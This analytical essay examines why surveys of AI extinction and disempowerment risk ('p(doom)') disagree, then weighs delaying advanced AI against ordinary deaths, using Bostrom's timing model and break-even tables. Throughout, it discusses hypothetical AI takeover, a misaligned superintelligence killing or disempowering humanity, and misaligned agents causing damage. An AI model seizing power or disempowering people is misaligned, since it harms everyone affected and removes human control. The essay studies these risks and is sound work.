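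A future in which people live comfortably but have no power is similar in severity to extinction when compared with an ideal future, but not when compared with the present. Suppose two researchers both expect a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 60 percent chance that people live well under AI rule. Asked for the probability of doom, the researcher who compares outcomes with an ideal future could correctly answer 65 percent, while the one who compares them with the present could correctly answer 5 percent.

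Public discussion often omits the disempowerment half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that presented the median as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

The 2023 figures are now out of date. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes a newer AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave them at least a 25 percent chance. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish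 less than they used to.

Someone who gives a high estimate may still worry more about other things. In the same survey, 83 percent said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

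*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers came to about 10 percent. The result is hardly independent support for the researchers' median, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about these estimates. The paper's title replaces the question's wording with the broader term "existential risk".

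In February 2026, organisers asked people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future in which humanity deliberately handed power to successors who kept many of its values. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today. A critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas.

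Some surveys instead measure harm against the present. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. The examples given of a "catastrophic" outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that if AI developed without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks were each more than 10 percent likely to cause such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. By this standard, a permanent loss of human control might not count as catastrophic if it were peaceful, although a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused more than $100 billion in losses.

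| Survey | Outcome | Median answer | Would comfort without power count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | A future worth drastically less than it could have been, because AI systems don't do what was intended | 30% | Yes, if the lost resources matter |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | Unclear |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | 10% | Unclear |
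| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Yes, on a literal reading |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | No single figure | Probably not |

The differences in the third column come partly from wording and partly from the surveys having reached very different people. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard answered almost the same question that AI Impacts used, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are probably more worried than most.

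The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with a good forecasting record, asks about each outcome separately, so nobody has to decide whether they all add up to doom. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, it asked in 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives roughly a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Another question asks about losses from cybercrime.

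However, even when precise wording ensures that people are estimating the same event, their estimates can differ widely. In an older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100. Seven people answered zero. The other estimates ranged from under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th.

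### Deadlines and conditions

Individuals' estimates also often cover different time periods. In the *L.A. Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The summary at the top of the article says "this decade" instead, which leaves about four years rather than ten.

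*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams gave that condition a 40 percent chance, this scenario would contribute 28 percentage points to his overall estimate.

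Irving's figure also appears in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the series includes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that most of those who agreed to talk had something to say.

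Headlines can also name a different outcome from the one a source describes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The quotation doesn't mention extinction, and in 2023 Christiano thought most people would survive about half of all takeovers.

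These estimates rest on arguments and intuition rather than measurement, because there are no past cases of superintelligent AI to count. In IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says that nobody knows how to estimate it.

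### A low chance of death and a high chance of loss

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, argued in July 2025 that someone can have a p(doom) of 20 percent and still think an existential catastrophe is 90 to 98 percent likely. For example, suppose someone expects the following:

- a 15 percent chance of extinction
- a 5 percent chance that people survive in terrible conditions
- a 75 percent chance that people live well in the solar system while AIs keep the other galaxies
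- a 5 percent chance that people thrive and control their own future

If doom means that living people die or suffer terribly, its probability is 20 percent. Under Bostrom's definition, the third outcome also counts as an existential catastrophe, so the total is 95 percent.

Nesov worries that people can use the vagueness of "doom" to make their views easier to defend. Someone might announce a low p(doom) while privately expecting AIs to take almost everything beyond Earth, or announce a very high one but give extinction only a 50 percent chance, with comfortable disempowerment making up most of the rest. He mentions an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put existential risk at between 0 and 10 percent. Under Bostrom's definition, that estimate would mean humanity is at least 90 percent likely to keep most of its potential, which Nesov considers an unusual claim. The estimate is much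 more ordinary if Mann meant extinction.

In a companion post, *Levels of Doom*, Nesov says some people assume that disempowerment implies extinction, while others see it as a good way to live. Many people already feel disempowered but fine. So a warning about extinction may not move someone who expects to be spared, and a reply that addresses only extinction may not answer someone who cares just as much about losing control. Nesov recommends that people stop using "doom" and say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is.

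That would make Christiano's numbers clearer, but they still wouldn't include every expected loss. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6 percent, defined as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent. Yet it holds that most of the value at stake is lost for reasons other than AI causing extinction. For example, people could remain in charge and still waste nearly all of the future's potential value.

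Some of Nesov's commenters reject the broad definition. One argues that most people judge the future by comparing it with what they have now, so a failure to gain other galaxies doesn't belong in the same category as violent death. Nesov replies that humanity is the only known intelligent species in reach of those galaxies, so it can reasonably count on a large share of them unless it gives them up. Another commenter thinks AIs would probably look after the universe better than people would, and worries only about doom.

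One commenter sets a higher threshold, normally counting a future as an existential catastrophe only if humanity loses more than 99.999 percent of its potential, because a future with 1 percent of that potential could still be incredibly good. The comfortable world in the earlier numerical example would still count as a catastrophe, since it achieves less than a billionth of the best attainable value.

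The same commenter also suggests measuring the future in units equal to the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and counting any future worth 1,000 units or less as extremely poor. If each of those lives were worth as much as an average life in the earlier example, a generation of 8 billion people living ten times as well would be worth 80 units. The comfortable world would then count as extremely poor only if it lasted twelve generations or fewer.

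## How the choice of baseline affects whether to delay advanced AI

Delaying advanced AI lowers the chance of disaster if researchers use the extra time well. But about 170,000 people die every day, and an AI that could cure diseases and reverse ageing might save many of them. Whether to delay depends on whose lives count, and on whether missing out on a much longer life counts as a loss.

### Two verdicts from 2003

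In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom begins with the case for settling space quickly. He calculates that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if stars support only biological humans.

He then argues that a total utilitarian should put safety first anyway, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses about 1 percent of it. Waiting that long is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by a single percentage point. By the same arithmetic, one year's delay is worthwhile if it removes a ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk. (Writers on the long-term future now often use the title of Bostrom's essay for the value lost if humanity never expands into space, though he used it for the loss from expanding late.)

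The verdict changes on a "person-affecting" view, which gives no weight to creating new happy people. Someone who holds this view wants living people, not just their distant descendants, to survive long enough to enjoy advanced technology. They have to weigh the risk that living people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom did not say in 2003 how the two risks compare.

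### Does the case for delay assume that humans matter more?

Matthew Barnett argues that the standard case for delay, which applies Bostrom's reasoning to AI, also relies on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that took over could still settle the galaxies, and their lives might be as valuable as human ones. A utilitarian who doesn't mind which species enjoys the future would then have little reason to prevent the takeover.

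Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could complete the case for delay by showing that AIs won't be conscious, or that their goals would produce less well-being than human goals would, but he doesn't think defenders of delay have offered much evidence for either. When a critic objected that equating the value of an AI civilisation with that of a human one is a strong claim, he replied that there is too little evidence either way, so people should suspend judgement.

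But suspending judgement doesn't make the two civilisations equally valuable on average. Suppose a utilitarian expects the AI civilisation to be worth 90 percent as much as the human one. Preventing a takeover saves a tenth as much value as preventing an asteroid strike, but a one-percentage-point reduction in risk still justifies a delay of a million years. If, as Christiano guesses, the AI's own flourishing would make up for a quarter of the loss, the same reduction would justify a delay of 7.5 million years. The utilitarian case for delay fails only if the AI civilisation's expected value is almost exactly equal to humanity's, or higher.

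Barnett is right that the argument needs a premise about AI civilisations, though a weak one would be enough. Value fragility would be more than enough if the values in question were utilitarian. But most humans aren't utilitarians, so the future they would build might also be nearly worthless by utilitarian standards, and fragility alone doesn't show whether that future would be worse than one built by AIs.

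Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. He thinks their interests still favour speed unless the risk is high, because an AI able to wipe out humanity could almost certainly transform medicine too. He suggests that acceleration is the more pragmatic personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 percent. However, the case for waiting also depends on how much delay would reduce the risk. A 10 percent risk that researchers could eliminate next year is a good reason to wait, but a 40 percent risk that nobody can reduce may not be.

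### How much safety must a year buy?

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8 percent of 8 billion. Suppose a successful AI would have saved all of them and would give everyone the same long life. Let d be the share of people who die during a year's delay, p the chance that AI kills everyone if it launches now, and p′ the chance if it launches a year later. Waiting gives the average person a better chance of reaching that long life when

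(1 − d)(1 − p′) > 1 − p,

which means that the delay has to lower the risk by more than d(1 − p)/(1 − d). With d at 0.8 percent, the break-even points are as follows.

| Risk if AI launches now | Reduction needed from one year's delay | Share of the risk this removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 percentage points | 80% |
| 10% | 0.73 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.65 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 0.8% |
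| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

The reduction in risk required to justify delay gets smaller as the risk itself rises, because people who die while waiting lose less if the AI would probably have killed them anyway. At a risk of 10 percent, the required reduction is roughly three-quarters of a percentage point, over seven million times the reduction that would be enough for Bostrom's total utilitarian.

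The rule also shows when to stop waiting. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 7.5 percent, and if it halves each year, until it is down to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation probably overstates the harm of delay. New treatments take time to reach people, and if AI would have prevented only half of the year's deaths, the delay would need to reduce risk by only half as much to be justified. The calculation also assigns no value to the year spent waiting, although people would be living their ordinary lives.

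Individuals can also differ greatly from the average. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, facing a 20 percent risk from AI, should want a year's delay only if it cuts that risk by at least about 9 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, should want the delay even if it reduces the risk from AI very slightly.

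### Bostrom's model for existing people

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the timing that would be best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching now is better than never launching when

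(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it goes badly. Any risk below about 97 percent passes this test. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom also models later launches by adding an annual death rate and assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the delays that maximise average remaining life.

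| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The risk is still high after these delays. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people launch after about nine years, with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. If each year of waiting lost a billionth of the future's value, a total utilitarian would wait about 170 years, by which time everyone alive today would be dead. If civilisation also faced a 0.1 percent chance of destruction each year from other causes, the total utilitarian would wait only about 38 years.

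Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, about three times the real one. He gets it by dividing 1 by 40, the average number of years people have left, which would be right if everyone had the same chance of dying every year. In reality, most deaths are decades away. The harm from a short delay comes from the deaths that happen during it, so the model overstates that harm.

The correction can make the best delay much longer. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, an annual death rate of 0.8 percent lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years. The people alive today would be older by then and more likely to die each year, but even if their death rate had risen to 1 percent, the best delay would be about eight and a half years.

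The results also depend on how people value their future. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is zero. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops back to zero. It rises to 4.4 years if, in addition, each extra year of life matters a little less than the one before.

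Bostrom takes this last adjustment, which is mild, from health economics research. Someone with these preferences would accept a fair coin flip between dying at once and living about 2.6 times as long as they otherwise would, a gamble many people would refuse.

In a later version of the model, the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study that system. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. That is exactly how long the two fast periods last, so the result mostly reflects an assumption about when safety research will slow down.

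### Missed gains and actual losses

The model counts only living people. In it, someone who dies of old age during a delay loses 1,400 years, the same as someone killed by an AI, because losses aren't measured against the lives people have today. A person could instead hold that dying at 85 after an ordinary life is no injury, and that an AI that kills a 30-year-old takes away the 50 years she expected to live. On that view, delay harms almost nobody, and even a small risk from AI is hard to justify. Concern for living people therefore favours speed only if missed gains matter about as much as losses.

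A launch can also pass a test based on averages when hardly anyone would call it a good decision. Bostrom says his risk figure can equally stand for the share of people who die. If a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years. That is more than 40, so the launch would pass.

Bostrom adds that because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, the tolerable chance of creating one could be as high as 100 percent, depending on how it treats the survivors. If half of humanity died and the rest lived out their normal lives, the average remaining lifespan would fall from 40 years to 20. For the launch to break even, about 3 percent of the survivors would have to live the 1,400 years.

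Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out other omissions. One said that AI could make life worse than death, for example if the people who controlled it kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If such lives were as far below zero in value as the lives in a good outcome are above it, and lasted as long, each percentage point of that risk would count as much as two percentage points of extinction risk. Another wrote that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting life-years ignores these wishes. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

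Bostrom introduced the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that it leaves out important factors, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he would have a reason to want a slower pace even if he didn't care about distant generations.

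Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same difference in perspective. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, perhaps because they would launch sooner.

### Can one policy serve both?

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that backing off from superintelligence "for the foreseeable future" is best for both living people and the long-term future. They want humanity to build it eventually, after learning much more. They answer the charge of favouring humans much as *Value is Fragile* does, by arguing that a hastily built superintelligence probably wouldn't want other kinds of minds to flourish.

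If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the interests of living people and those of future generations agree for a long time. With a 99 percent risk, Bostrom's model gives a delay of 16 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year and 36 years if it falls by a hundredth. But most people now over 40 would die before a fifty-year delay ended. And someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and expects it to fall slowly faces a conflict between the two sets of interests. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conflict because they are nearly certain of disaster, so their reply won't persuade people who are less certain.

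In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that expecting an AI takeover to kill 25 percent of humanity rather than 90 percent probably shouldn't much change what people do. That is clearly right for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, because humanity would probably lose most of that future either way.

Whether to delay is less clear for someone who cares about living people. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of takeover by 2 percentage points. If takeovers kill 90 percent of people on average, the delay lowers the risk of death by 1.8 points, more than twice the break-even amount. If they kill 25 percent, it lowers the risk by only half a point, which is below break-even for most levels of risk. A delay that lowered the chance of takeover by 5 points would exceed break-even on either estimate. Greenblatt's remark therefore holds on the present baseline only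 when delay has a large effect.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeals first to people now alive. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opens with the diseases AI might cure and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The dangers he lists, including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, would also harm living people. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warns that misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to 12 months.

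He believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If the risk of death from AI is 10 percent, a two-year delay has to cut that risk by about 1.5 percentage points to offset the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. A great reduction would easily do that, so his proposal doesn't depend on any premise about distant galaxies. It does depend on how much researchers could achieve in that time, and he offers his view on this only as a belief.

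Other warnings that month used the same baseline. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned because he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again stresses medicine and poverty. He objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of Bostrom's model, but the later versions let the risk fall.

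Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei, who rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Bostrom is warier of international bans, which he fears could become permanent or push development into secret programmes.

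Whether Lifland's goal serves living people depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose the risk of death is 20 percent and "very small" means 1 percent. If the risk halves each year, reaching 1 percent takes a little over four years, and living people gain from nearly all of the wait. If it falls by a tenth each year, reaching 1 percent takes about 28 years. After the first decade or so, each further year of waiting would lose more living people to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would save, and the case for waiting longer would have to depend mainly on the benefit to people who haven't been born.
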